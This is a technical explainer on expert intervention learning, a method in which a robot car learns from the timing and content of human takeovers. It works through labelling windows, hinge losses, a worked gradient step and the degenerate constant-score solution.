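# Learning from human takeovers as constraints: expert intervention learning

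## What a human takeover tells a learning system

Expert intervention learning (EIL) is a method for training robots under human supervision. A person watches the robot work, takes control when its behaviour becomes unacceptable, and hands control back once the trouble is over. The robot learns from the person's corrective actions and their timing. EIL treats behaviour that the person let pass as acceptable, and behaviour that led up to a takeover as unacceptable. The method is a form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from human examples instead of a programmed measure of success. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced EIL, and their journal article *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021) describes it more fully.

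The test vehicle was a one-tenth-scale model car. Suppose such a car is learning to take a sharp right-hand corner in a corridor while a person watches, ready to override it. It drives itself for 40 steps, each one a decision about where to steer. For the first 25 it holds a reasonable line and the person does nothing. Then it turns in too early and swerves towards the wall. The person takes over at step 41, spends 12 steps steering the car back to the middle of the corridor, and lets go.

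In this run, the person tolerated the early driving but not the swerve, and then showed a way out of it in 12 steps of steering. Those 12 steps are the explicit signal, because the person performed the right actions and a learner can copy them. The implicit signal is what a learner can infer from the 40 steps in which the person did not touch the controls, given that we know when the person took over.

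The car is the learner and the person is the supervisor. At each step the car is in some state (here its position, heading and speed) and picks an action. For Spencer and colleagues, an action is one of 64 short paths computed in advance; the car starts along the chosen path, then checks its state and chooses again. The rule that maps each state to an action is the learner's policy, written π. The task is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, a fixed run length T, and a distribution of starting states. The textbook version also has a reward, a number that scores every step, but EIL does not use one. Nobody has specified a reward for good cornering, so whatever the car learns about good and bad driving has to come from the person.

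### Why copying the expert is not enough

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. An expert drives, the system records the states and the expert's actions, and a standard supervised learning algorithm fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. All the training data comes from the expert's driving. A learner that is slightly worse than the expert drifts into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow. This mismatch between training states and encountered states is usually called covariate shift.

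*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes a small drone that had to fly through a forest using a single camera. Human pilots avoid trees early, so most of the recorded flight was straight, with trees off to the side. The controller cloned from these flights was imperfect, and the drone was soon heading for a tree at closer range than any pilot had allowed. Only a hard turn would have helped at that point, and the training data contained none.

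Let ε be the chance that the learner picks a wrong action in a state taken from the expert's runs. If mistakes didn't affect later states, a run of T steps would contain about Tε of them. But one early mistake can leave the learner in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run, so a mistake at any of the T steps can lead to up to T more. The expected total can therefore reach T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from this bound. It also shows that more demonstrations don't necessarily help. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a driver trained to copy an expert did not improve as expert laps were added. The laps were nearly identical and taught the driver nothing about recovering from its own mistakes.

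Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty if it uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner for giving low probability to the expert's action. Their result holds when the expert is deterministic, one policy serves for all time steps, and the learner's class of policies contains the expert's. Under those conditions, interaction with the expert brings no improvement in general. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run even when the system itself is stable, though expert data with good coverage avoid this. Someone building a robot rarely knows whether the learner's class contains the human driver's policy, and Foster and colleagues think interaction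 probably does help in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture. The case for interaction rests more on the results with drones and karts than on the T² bound.

### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstration. The learner then drives, the system records the states it reaches, and the expert supplies the right action for each. The system adds these labelled states to the earlier data, the learner retrains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. Over successive rounds, the data come to cover the states the learner actually reaches, including near-crashes. After 15 rounds in the game Super Tux Kart, with one lap of training per round, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off the track.

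Labelling is hard for the person who has to do it. In the drone experiments, the learner flew while the pilot moved a joystick, and the system recorded the pilot's commands without carrying them out. Pilots could easily choose between left and right, but they struggled to judge how far to turn without seeing the drone respond, and they turned too much. Their labels also came late because they were reacting to a drone that moved unexpectedly. Ross and colleagues dealt with this by drawing a line on the screen to show where the pilot's command would have led, and by letting pilots label afterwards from a recording played at a third of the speed. They also let the pilot take over to protect the drone from crashes. The team used the frequency of these takeovers indoors as a measure of progress, but did not use their timing in training.

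A system can reduce labelling by asking for help only when it is uncertain. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, treats these robot-gated requests as one of three ways to get expert input, alongside DAgger-style expert queries and takeovers at the human's discretion. Robot-gated requests depend on well-chosen thresholds, and they hand control to a person when the machine chooses. People do poorly under those conditions. They are sensitive to small delays, and a driver who repeatedly gains and loses control tends to overcorrect.

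*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore left the decision to the human (HG stands for human-gated). The learner drives until the supervisor judges that it has entered an unsafe part of the state space. The supervisor then takes the wheel, keeps it without interruption until the car is safe, and presses a button to give it back. The training data contains only the steps under human control and an initial set of ordinary demonstrations. From the cornering run, HG-DAgger keeps the 12 recovery steps and discards the other 40.

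HG-DAgger does use the takeover moments for one purpose, to set a threshold between safe and risky states. Kelly and colleagues train several neural networks side by side and measure how far the networks' outputs disagree, a quantity they call doubt. They record the doubt at each takeover and average the last quarter of these readings to get the threshold. It helps people judge the finished policy but plays no part in training. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a recent proposal for blending human and robot control, still cites HG-DAgger and EIL as its examples of the human-gated approach. The two methods differ in how they use the time before a takeover.

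### The good-enough region

To learn from that time one needs an assumption about why the supervisor was sitting still. Spencer and colleagues assume the following:

1. The supervisor regards a certain set of state-action pairs, G, as good enough.
2. While the learner stays in G, the supervisor does not take over, even if the learner acts differently from how the supervisor would have acted.
3. As soon as the learner leaves G, the supervisor takes over and steers back into it.

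Kelly and colleagues had already described a "permitted set" of states. G contains pairs of a state and an action, so it can include one action in a given state and exclude another. For example, when a car is half a metre from the wall, G may include steering away but not steering closer.

The model depends heavily on the supervisor taking over "as soon as" the learner leaves G. If the supervisor always reacts at once, 25 steps without a takeover count as 25 approvals. If the supervisor may be slow or distracted, those steps are weaker evidence, and some of them are plain errors. HG-DAgger warns that its method is unsuitable wherever the human cannot quickly spot and react to danger. This matters more for EIL. In HG-DAgger, a late takeover reduces safety and makes the recovery start from an awkward position, whereas EIL may also label the dangerous driving as acceptable. Real supervisors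 don't fully match the model, and EIL doesn't follow it strictly either. Under a strict reading, only the learner's final step before the takeover is outside G, because the supervisor would have reacted to any earlier offence. In practice, EIL blames a short stretch before the takeover, since a swerve is under way for some time before the car reaches the spot where the person intervenes.

Along with the model comes a different goal. Behaviour cloning and DAgger try to match the expert's action everywhere, and a learner that is to be right everywhere needs the expert's answer everywhere. Yet there are many decent lines through a corner, and the person watching does not much care which one the car takes. EIL asks only that the car drive well enough for the person to leave it alone. In symbols, it looks for the policy π that minimises

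Pr[(s, π(s)) ∉ G] + λ · Pr[π(s′) ≠ π_E(s′)]

Here s is a state the learner reaches while it is in control, s′ is a state the supervisor passes through after a takeover, and π_E is the supervisor's policy. The left-hand term is the share of time the learner spends outside the good-enough region. The right-hand term is the share of corrective actions the learner would get wrong, and the constant λ sets how much these errors count. Spencer and colleagues treat a takeover as the end of the learner's run, to keep human and machine driving separate in the calculation.

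The learner never sees G itself, only supervisor behaviour that reflects it, so the training loss has to stand in for G. But finding the border between tolerable and intolerable driving is a smaller job than finding the best action in every state, which is how EIL is meant to save human effort. The left-hand term does not reward the car for driving better than the supervisor insists on. This matters little for a task with many equally acceptable solutions, but when excellent performance is important, a supervisor who tolerates merely adequate behaviour will end up with a mediocre robot.

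### Reading a trainer's silence

The idea that inaction carries information is older than EIL. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied people training a virtual dog to chase off rats. The trainers could press one button to reward the dog, another to punish it, or neither. The study started from real dog training, where doing nothing signals disapproval if the trainer otherwise gives treats for good behaviour, and approval if the trainer only ever punishes.

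They model this probabilistically. Suppose a trainer misjudges 5% of actions and stays silent after 90% of those that seem right and 10% of those that seem wrong. Silence then follows a correct action with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and an incorrect one with probability 0.14. Each silence therefore multiplies the odds that the action was right by about six. For a trainer who mostly rewards, the two probabilities swap, and silence becomes evidence that the action was wrong.

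Loftin and colleagues tested the value of interpreting a trainer's silence in a simulated grid world, with a trainer who mostly punished. A learner that took silence as approval worked out the intended task after an average of 51 steps and 11 explicit signals from the trainer. A learner that ignored silence needed 191 steps and 37 signals, and one that took silence as disapproval failed to find the task in most runs. The simulated trainer followed the model by construction, so the sizes of the effects mean little outside it, but the pattern is still instructive.

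The supervisor in EIL resembles a trainer who only punishes, because both do nothing while things go well and step in when something goes wrong. Loftin and colleagues' volunteers trained this way in only 6 of the 227 sessions in the first two studies, and mainly rewarded in 125. But those volunteers had a reward button, whereas a person supervising a self-driving car can show approval only by not intervening.

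Spencer and colleagues cite this work among the techniques they build on. In 2020 they replaced the buttons with takeovers, so that one human act both marks the preceding behaviour as bad and demonstrates something better. They presented the method that July at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems and reported that the car had learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control. The journal version, which appeared online in October 2021 and in the 2022 volume of *Autonomous Robots*, updated the proofs and added a constructed case in which HG-DAgger fails and an experiment with an inconsistent supervisor.

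HG-DAgger and EIL can learn from the same recordings. In the cornering run, both learn from the 12 steps of human steering, but only EIL also learns from the 40 steps before them. Spencer and colleagues point out that removing the implicit part of EIL's loss leaves HG-DAgger. So the question is what learning from those 40 steps adds to copying the corrections, and with what kind of supervisor it does harm.

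## Labelling a recorded run and writing the loss

The log of a supervised run contains the state, the action and the driver (learner or supervisor) at every step. EIL converts this log into labels, and the labels into a loss that a standard optimiser can minimise. The interaction model does not specify how long before a takeover the learner's actions should be labelled as bad, or the exact form of the loss. The loss that Spencer and colleagues print is flawed because a constant score reduces it to zero, though such a score is useless for driving.

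### Three sets of state-action pairs

Spencer and colleagues divide each episode at the takeover, into a learner's stretch and a supervisor's stretch. Two fractions between 0 and 1 then decide the labels. α_L is the share of the learner's stretch, counted back from the takeover, that counts as unacceptable. α_E is the share of the supervisor's stretch, counted forward from the takeover, that also counts as unacceptable. The rule fills three sets:

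- Acceptable pairs: the first 1 − α_L of the learner's stretch.
- Unacceptable pairs: the last α_L of the learner's stretch and the first α_E of the supervisor's.
- Corrective pairs: the whole of the supervisor's stretch.

Suppose a run lasts 70 steps and the supervisor takes over after step 50. With a pre-takeover window of 15 steps, α_L is 15/50, or 0.3. Let α_E be 0. Steps 1 to 35 are then acceptable (35 pairs), steps 36 to 50 are unacceptable (15 pairs), and steps 51 to 70 are corrective (20 pairs).

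The sets can overlap, because a supervisor who takes over mid-swerve may take the right action in a bad state. If α_E were 0.1, steps 51 and 52 would be both corrective and unacceptable, and the run would yield 72 labels from 70 steps. The two labels are consistent. "Unacceptable" means that the pair's score should be above the threshold, and "corrective" means that it should be below the scores of all other actions in that state. Together they imply that every action available at step 51 is unacceptable and that the supervisor's is the least bad. Spencer and colleagues used α_E = 0 because their driver recovered quickly. They suggest that with a positive value, a car could learn to avoid the jerky first moments of a rescue.

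The rule uses fractions, but the window in the experiments is always 15 steps long, so α_L changes from run to run. In the cornering run described earlier, where the person took over after 40 steps, α_L would be 15/40, or 0.375.

Code for the rule has to handle three cases separately. If the supervisor takes over within the first 15 steps, the learner's whole stretch is labelled unacceptable. If nobody takes over, α_L has to be 0, or the last 15 steps of a faultless run will be labelled unacceptable. A recording with several takeovers has to be split into episodes, each with its own learner's stretch and supervisor's stretch.

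The papers use G for both the good-enough region and the set of pairs labelled acceptable, but the labelled set is only a guess at a small part of that region.

### Why the window is 15 steps long

Spencer and colleagues chose the window based on how their car plans, rather than on the supervisor's reaction time. Matching it to reaction time would mean blaming the last second before a takeover if people need a second to respond.

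Each of the car's 64 manoeuvres is a path predicted 15 steps ahead, or about three metres. The car carries out only the first control command before it chooses again, a scheme called model predictive control. An action is therefore a plan, and its features are averages over the predicted path.

Suppose the supervisor takes over just before the car clips a wall. That piece of wall came within range of the car's plans about 15 steps earlier, and the car has been choosing plans that led towards it since then. Spencer and colleagues note that a robot typically reaches a bad state after considering it for a full planning horizon, which is usually much longer than the supervisor's reaction time. Their figure of a few hundred expert samples in about a minute implies roughly five steps a second, so the 15 steps last about three seconds, which is plenty of time for an alert driver to react.

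A more general argument for blaming steps that the supervisor let pass comes from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), which considers which actions a policy can use if it is to keep interventions to a minimum. (Srinivasa also worked on EIL.) An action may never trigger an intervention itself and still be ruled out, because it leads to states from which an intervention is unavoidable. When a car enters a corner too fast, for example, the supervisor may not have intervened yet but will have to, whatever the car does next.

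This argument supports using a window but not any particular length. Pronovost and colleagues define a step as unacceptable only if the car could no longer avoid a takeover after it. That point may lie three steps before one takeover and 20 before another. A fixed window of 15 steps will therefore label some steps unacceptable when the car could still have recovered, and miss others after which a takeover was unavoidable.

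The planning argument also does not apply to every robot. A policy that outputs one steering angle at a time has no 15-step plan, so its builder has to estimate the window from reaction times or by experiment. A longer window is not always safer. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, got poor results when they labelled every step in a 30-step window unacceptable, probably because some of those steps were good.

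### Turning human steering into one of 64 manoeuvres

The learner's own steps are easy to label, because the log records which manoeuvre the car chose. The supervisor's steps need converting, because a person steers continuously while the learner can only pick manoeuvres from its library. A corrective pair therefore needs the library manoeuvre closest to what the person did.

For each corrective step, Spencer and colleagues take the path that the car followed under human control from that step onwards. They compare it with the 64 paths that the library predicts from the same state, and the nearest one, measured by Fréchet distance, becomes the expert action. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and each may slow down or stop but not turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both get from start to finish. The distance is zero if two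 cars trace the same curve but one slows down halfway, although comparing their positions second by second would show a gap.

The conversion loses some information. If the person turns more sharply than any manoeuvre in the library, the learner receives the sharpest one available. Near the end of a takeover, few recorded steps remain to compare, so the builder has to shorten the comparison or drop those steps. Two neighbouring manoeuvres may also fit the human path almost equally well, yet one becomes the expert action and the other has to score worse. The simulated version of the experiment doesn't have these problems, because its supervisor picks from the same 64 manoeuvres as the learner.

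### Three constraints on one score

EIL trains a score function Q(s, a), which is a cost. In each state the learner picks the action with the lowest score:

π(s) = argmin over a of Q(s, a)

The letter Q comes from reinforcement learning, where it stands for a forecast of future reward. This forecast has to satisfy the Bellman equation, which makes the value of each step depend on the value of the next, so a crash also lowers the values of the steps before it. EIL drops this equation because it has no rewards to forecast. A takeover can therefore affect the scores of earlier steps only through the labels, and the hand-set pre-takeover window partly replaces the backward spread that the Bellman equation provides.

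Each of the three sets then gives a constraint:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for every acceptable pair.
- Q(s, a) > B for every unacceptable pair.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every corrective pair and every other action a′ available in the same state.

B is the reference level that separates acceptable from unacceptable values of the learner's own score. It is easy to confuse with B_E, the threshold at which a simulated supervisor takes over. Unlike B, B_E affects which runs end in a takeover and therefore what data the learner gets.

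The constraints on acceptable and unacceptable pairs carry the implicit signal. Each one restricts the level of a single score, that of the action the learner took. The constraints on corrective pairs carry the explicit signal and restrict only the order of the scores within one state. The 70-step run gives 35 constraints from acceptable pairs, 15 from unacceptable pairs and 20 × 63 = 1,260 from corrective pairs, because each expert action has to score better than 63 alternatives.

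Ideally, one would choose the parameters θ of Q to break as few constraints as possible. But the number of broken constraints makes a poor training objective. It stays the same under almost every small change in θ and then jumps, so it gives an optimiser no direction to move in. Spencer and colleagues replace it with hinge losses, which are zero when a constraint holds and grow in proportion to the violation when it does not:

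- Acceptable pair: max(0, Q(s, a) − B)
- Unacceptable pair: max(0, B − Q(s, a))
- Corrective pair: the sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

The total loss adds the two threshold terms to λ times the imitation term for corrective pairs. With a very large λ, this is in effect HG-DAgger. With λ near zero, the learner ignores the supervisor's actions and learns only from the timing of the interventions. Spencer and colleagues warn that either extreme wastes half the feedback, and they used λ = 1 throughout.

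Even at λ = 1, the balance between the two parts of the loss depends on how the program combines the terms. If it adds up all the terms in the 70-step run, the loss contains 1,260 comparisons and only 50 threshold terms. If it first averages over each kind of step, as the formal version of the objective does, the balance is different, though each corrective step still carries up to 63 comparisons. A builder who copies λ = 1 should therefore also check whether the program sums or averages. In the appendix to the journal article, λ multiplies the threshold terms instead of the imitation term. This makes no difference at λ = 1, but at any other value it reverses the effect of raising λ.

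The sum over alternatives is also a choice. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, train a game-playing system partly by requiring the demonstrator's action to beat every alternative by a margin. Their Q is a reward, so higher is better. Written as a cost, their supervised loss for one state is

Q(s, a_E) − min over a of [Q(s, a) − l(a_E, a)]

where a_E is the demonstrator's action and l is the margin, which is zero when a is a_E and positive otherwise. Only the worst offender counts. Suppose that ten alternatives each score 0.1 below the expert action and that the margin is negligible. The worst-offender loss is then 0.1, while EIL's sum is 1.0, and one step of training pushes on all ten. *Policy learning in SE(3) action spaces* (2020), which deals with robots whose actions are positions and orientations in space, reports that penalising every alternative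 within the margin did much better than penalising only the worst when there were many actions. That favours EIL's sum for a library of 64 manoeuvres, at the price of giving the imitation term more weight.

### One step of learning, by hand

On the model car the score is a weighted sum of features:

Q(s, a) = θ · f(s, a)

Each manoeuvre has five features. Four are averages over the predicted path: whether it crosses a boundary, how sharply it curves, how far it is from the nearest obstacle and how far it is from the reference route. The fifth always equals 1. Closeness to the wall, curvature and the constant 1 are enough for a calculation on paper. In this example, the starting weights are (1, 0.5, −0.6), with B = 0 and λ = 1.

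The data consist of one acceptable pair, one unacceptable pair and one corrective pair. In the corrective pair, the expert action is a hard turn away from the wall, and the only alternative is to carry straight on. The score for the acceptable pair is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.3. The other scores are calculated the same way.

| Pair | Features | Score before | Loss before | Score after | Loss after |
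|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | (0.2, 0.2, 1) | −0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Unacceptable | (0.4, 0.2, 1) | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Expert action | (0.5, 0.8, 1) | 0.3 | 0.2 (against the alternative) | 0.382 | 0.14 (against the alternative) |
| Alternative | (0.7, 0, 1) | 0.1 | – | 0.242 | – |

Before the update, the acceptable pair is below the threshold and adds nothing to the loss. The unacceptable pair is also below the threshold but should be above it, so it adds 0.1. The hard turn scores 0.2 more than going straight, so the learner would go straight, which adds another 0.2. The total loss is 0.3.

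To reduce the loss, one moves the weights against its slope. This slope is generally called a subgradient because a hinge has a corner where the slope is not unique, but no pair in the example is at a corner. The acceptable pair contributes nothing to the slope. The unacceptable pair contributes minus its features, (−0.4, −0.2, −1). The comparison contributes the features of the expert action minus those of the alternative, (−0.2, 0.8, 0). The sum is (−0.6, 0.6, −1). A step of size 0.1 in the opposite direction gives the weights (1.06, 0.44, −0.5) and lowers the loss to 0.14.

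Three more steps of the same size bring the loss to 0.072, 0.008 and then 0, where the weights are (1.16, 0.22, −0.4). The hard turn now scores 0.356 and going straight scores 0.412, so the learner turns. The initial curvature penalty was heavy enough that the hard turn scored worse than going straight towards the wall. The expert action scores better only if the curvature weight is less than a quarter of the wall weight, as it is after training.

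### What the constant feature does

The constant feature adds the same amount to every manoeuvre's score, so its weight cannot change which manoeuvre scores lowest. The weight only moves the scores up or down relative to B, which is why the value of B hardly matters. In the 2020 paper, Spencer and colleagues set B to zero, saying that it "absorbs into the bias".

It also means that part of the progress in the example did not affect how the car drives. In the first step, the score of the unacceptable pair rose by 0.112, and 0.1 of that came from the constant. Without corrective data, training could satisfy the unacceptable labels through the constant alone and leave the car's driving unchanged.

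The learner can't satisfy the threshold terms by raising the constant alone, because the data include both acceptable and unacceptable pairs. Raising the constant also raises the values of the acceptable pairs, which eventually cross the threshold. In the example, the two kinds of pair differ only in closeness to the wall, by 0.2, so the learner needs a positive weight on closeness to separate them. It therefore learns from the implicit signal alone that walls are bad. The threshold terms let it learn from the contrast between the steps that the supervisor let pass and the steps just before a takeover. If those steps have similar features, it can learn little from them.

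The same reasoning helps with Spencer and colleagues' claim about the window, that badly chosen values of α_L and α_E make performance degrade smoothly towards that of HG-DAgger. This is easy to confirm at the extremes for a linear score with a constant feature and α_E at 0. If the window shrinks to nothing and every learner step is acceptable, a low enough constant satisfies all the threshold constraints whatever the other weights are, so only the imitation term still affects the driving. If every learner step is unacceptable, a high enough constant does the same. Between the extremes this is not guaranteed. A window that is somewhat too long labels good driving as bad, which can pull the other weights in the wrong direction. Spencer and colleagues report no experiment that varies the window, so they assert the smooth degradation between the extremes without testing it.

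### A constant score has zero loss

Suppose that Q(s, a) equals B for every state and action. Each acceptable pair, each unacceptable pair and each comparison in a corrective state then adds max(0, B − B) = 0 to the loss. The total loss is zero, which is a minimum because the loss can never be negative. With a linear score and B = 0, setting all the weights to zero is enough to reach it.

Such a constant score is useless because all 64 manoeuvres tie, and the car will take whichever one the program lists first. The original constraints exclude it because two of the three kinds are strict inequalities. In the 70-step run, it violates 1,275 of the 1,310 constraints: all 15 on unacceptable pairs and all 1,260 comparisons. But a hinge does not penalise these violations, because it measures their size, which is zero.

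With B = 0, the learner can also lower the loss by shrinking its scores, without changing any decision. Halving all the weights halves every score and therefore the loss. In the example, the weights (0.5, 0.25, −0.3) give a loss of 0.15, almost as low as the 0.14 after an actual learning step, but the learner still drives straight at the wall.

Spencer and colleagues report no margin or normalisation to prevent this, but their car did learn to drive, so training evidently did not end at a constant score. An optimiser that starts from non-zero weights may reach a useful solution first, as it did above after four steps. This works when some useful set of weights satisfies all the constraints. But real supervisors are inconsistent, and when their labels conflict, a constant score may be the only one with zero loss. An optimiser that exactly minimised the loss as printed would then return that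 constant score. The usual penalty on large weights makes this worse, because zero weights also minimise the penalty. The regret guarantee does not exclude this outcome, because it concerns the same loss.

The standard remedy is a margin m > 0:

- Acceptable pair: max(0, Q(s, a) − B + m)
- Unacceptable pair: max(0, B + m − Q(s, a))
- Corrective pair: the sum over a′ ≠ a of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) + m)

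Acceptable scores now have to be at or below B − m, unacceptable scores have to be at or above B + m, and the expert action has to score better by at least m. A constant score of B gives a loss of m for every constraint, or 0.3 in the worked example with m = 0.1. The weights reached after four steps give a loss of 0.044, all of it because the hard turn scores better by 0.056 instead of 0.1. One more step of size 0.1 gives weights of (1.18, 0.14, −0.4) and a loss of zero.

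With m = 1 and λ = 1, each broken constraint adds at least 1 to the loss, so the sum of the hinges is at least as large as the number of broken constraints. The printed loss can be far smaller than that number, since a thousand violations of 0.0001 each add up to only 0.1.

For a linear score with B = 0 and no penalty on the weights, the size of the margin only sets the scale of the weights, because multiplying both by ten leaves every decision unchanged. With a weight penalty, the size matters because a larger margin needs larger weights to satisfy it. The margin can also vary between alternatives. Hester and colleagues define it as a function of the two actions, and a builder could let it grow with the Fréchet distance between the two paths. Two nearly identical manoeuvres would then need only a tiny gap between their scores, which eases the problem of near-ties in the library.

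Fixing the length of the weight vector, excluding the constant from that length, also rules out the useless solution, because the weights cannot shrink to zero. But the permitted weights then lie on the surface of a sphere. The average of two different points on a sphere is not on the sphere, so the problem is no longer convex.

### When the loss is convex

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Convex losses are convenient to optimise because any local minimum is also a global one. Spencer and colleagues use hinges for this reason and assume in a footnote that Q is convex in its parameters, but that assumption is not quite enough to guarantee a convex loss.

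A hinge max(0, g(θ)) is convex whenever g is convex. For acceptable pairs, g is Q − B, so a convex Q is enough. For unacceptable pairs, g is B − Q, which is convex when Q is concave. If Q is convex instead, the loss for an unacceptable pair may not be. For example, if θ is a single number, Q = θ² and B = 1, that loss is max(0, 1 − θ²), which is not convex because it is 0 at θ = −1 and θ = 1 but 1 at θ = 0, halfway between them.

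For both threshold terms to be convex whatever the threshold B, Q must be both convex and concave in θ, which means it must be linear, with or without an added constant. Other functions can work for a single fixed threshold. For example, Q = B + θ³ makes both terms convex. A linear Q also makes the imitation term convex, because the difference between two linear functions is linear.

A model that is linear in its parameters can still use arbitrarily complicated features of the state, provided that training adjusts only the weights on those features. Spencer and colleagues do this in an experiment on CarRacing, a simulated driving game, where the supervisor is itself a neural network with eight hidden units. The learner uses the outputs of those eight units as its features and trains only a new output layer for three steering actions. This layer has 27 parameters (8 × 3 weights and 3 biases),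 and the loss is convex in them. With a human supervisor, a network trained on a related task could supply the features instead.

Even with a linear score, fitting the weights is a convex problem only for a fixed set of recordings. Changing the weights changes where the car goes next, and this dependence is not convex.

### Using the constraints with a neural network

When the whole network is trained, the constraints and their hinges stay the same. The program computes the slope of Q with respect to all the network's weights instead of reading off a list of features, and the update is otherwise the same as in the worked example. Spencer and colleagues allow for this but note that their guarantee assumes a convex loss. The constant solution is no harder to reach, since a network only needs zero weights and a bias of B in its last layer, so a margin is at least as important as in the linear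 case.

Work on robot safety provides some evidence that threshold hinges can train deep networks. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, Ravula and Ramesh (2026) train a network to steer a seven-jointed robot arm around obstacles. The network represents a barrier function, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones and must not fall too quickly from one step to the next. The loss terms for safe and unsafe states are EIL's threshold terms with the sign reversed and a margin of 1. The network has four hidden layers of 2,048 units each. In tests with a fixed obstacle, the arm reached its target without a collision 75.6% of the time, 12 percentage points more than with the best of 35 versions of an ordinary collision classifier.

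That result shows that the hinges work when labels are exact and plentiful. Ravula and Ramesh took their labels from a geometric simulator and had 100,000 for collision states alone. An EIL learner has perhaps a thousand labels and infers them from when a person reached for the controls. A large network could also fit the errors in those labels.

*Learning to Nudge* (2026), on robots that push their way through clutter, uses the same pair of hinges without a margin. A barrier of zero everywhere would satisfy both of them, just as a constant score satisfies EIL's. But the full loss has another term, which for each pair of consecutive states costs

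max(0, (1 − γ) · b_now − b_next + σ)

Here b_now and b_next are the barrier's values at the two states, γ sets how fast the barrier may fall, and σ is a margin. If b is zero everywhere, this term equals σ for every transition, so a positive σ penalizes that useless solution. The margin can therefore be in a different part of the loss from the two threshold hinges, and a builder who copies only the hinges from such a system may lose the protection against the all-zero solution.

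Both barrier methods link each state to the next. Hester and colleagues also do this, by adding losses based on the Bellman equation to their imitation loss. They explain that the imitation loss alone would not constrain the values between consecutive states. EIL has no such link, so it has to compensate with its window of blame.

Hester and colleagues raise the further problem that demonstrations cover few of the possible actions, so a network can give arbitrary values to the rest. In EIL, an acceptable label puts a ceiling on the score of the one manoeuvre that the car tried. It does not require that manoeuvre to score lower than the other 63, which have no labels. A network could therefore satisfy every constraint in the data and still select an untried manoeuvre that happens to score lower. A linear score limits this freedom because the same five weights score every manoeuvre, so what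 is learned about walls from one manoeuvre applies to all of them. A network needs either features that generalise in a similar way or enough corrective steps to determine the ranking.

Continuous actions need a different design because there is no list of alternatives to sum over and no quick way to find the lowest-scoring action. Zhu and colleagues train a separate policy network to choose actions with low learned scores and to copy the expert's actions where those are available.

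A network also needs training data from the states it will meet. When Ravula and Ramesh placed obstacles at random, the arm's success rate fell to 33.0%. They traced the drop to covariate shift, since the training transitions came from a planner that ignored obstacles and the corrected planner visited different states. Like DAgger, EIL counters this shift by training in rounds.

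## Training in rounds and what the guarantee covers

Recordings of a learner go out of date as soon as the learner changes. Once training has cured the car of an early swerve, it gets further along the corridor and makes its next mistakes in places that no earlier run covered. Spencer and colleagues therefore alternate between driving and fitting:

1. Start with three empty datasets (acceptable, unacceptable and corrective pairs) and any policy.
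2. Let the current policy drive under supervision, and record the run and any takeover.
3. Label the pairs and add them to the datasets, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
4. Refit the score function to all the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, then return the policy that does best on validation.

On the model car, each round was one run of 50 to 70 steps from roughly the same starting point, and training lasted 24 rounds. Every method began with the same very bad weights and one full example run.

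Suppose the supervisor takes over after 20 steps in round 1 and after 40 steps in round 2, and each time needs 12 steps to recover, which ends the run. Round 3 lasts 70 steps without a takeover. With a 15-step window, the datasets grow like this:

| Round | Acceptable pairs added | Unacceptable pairs added | Corrective pairs added | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 12 | 5, 15, 12 |
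| 2 | 25 | 15 | 12 | 30, 30, 24 |
| 3 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 100, 30, 24 |

The old data still matter in round 3 because that run has only acceptable labels, which the constant in the score can satisfy by itself. If the program refitted on the latest run alone, the loss would not prevent the swerves from coming back. The table also shows acceptable pairs starting to outnumber the rest as the learner improves, so their influence grows each round if the program sums the loss terms. Spencer and colleagues suggest adjusting λ as the data grow.

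### Each round as a move in a game

Standard supervised learning assumes that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In EIL, the parameters θ determine where the car goes, and therefore which pairs enter the data. The same parameters are also used to score those pairs.

Ross and colleagues found a way round this for DAgger, and EIL adopts it. They separate the parameters that drive from the parameters under evaluation. In round i, the car drives with θ_i, and the resulting data define a loss function for any θ:

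ℓ_i(θ) = E_{d_i}[implicit loss of θ] + λ · E_{d_i^I}[imitation loss of θ]

Here d_i is the distribution of state-action pairs that the learner encounters when it drives with θ_i, and d_i^I is the distribution of pairs in the takeovers that follow. Both depend on θ_i but not on θ, so ℓ_i is convex in θ when the score is linear.

Training then becomes a repeated game. In each round the learner commits to θ_i, an opponent responds with a loss function ℓ_i, and the learner incurs the loss ℓ_i(θ_i). The opponent here is the combination of the corridor, the car's mechanics and the supervisor. It isn't adversarial, but results about such games hold for any sequence of losses, even an adversarial one, so they don't require a model of how a change in steering alters the states the car will reach.

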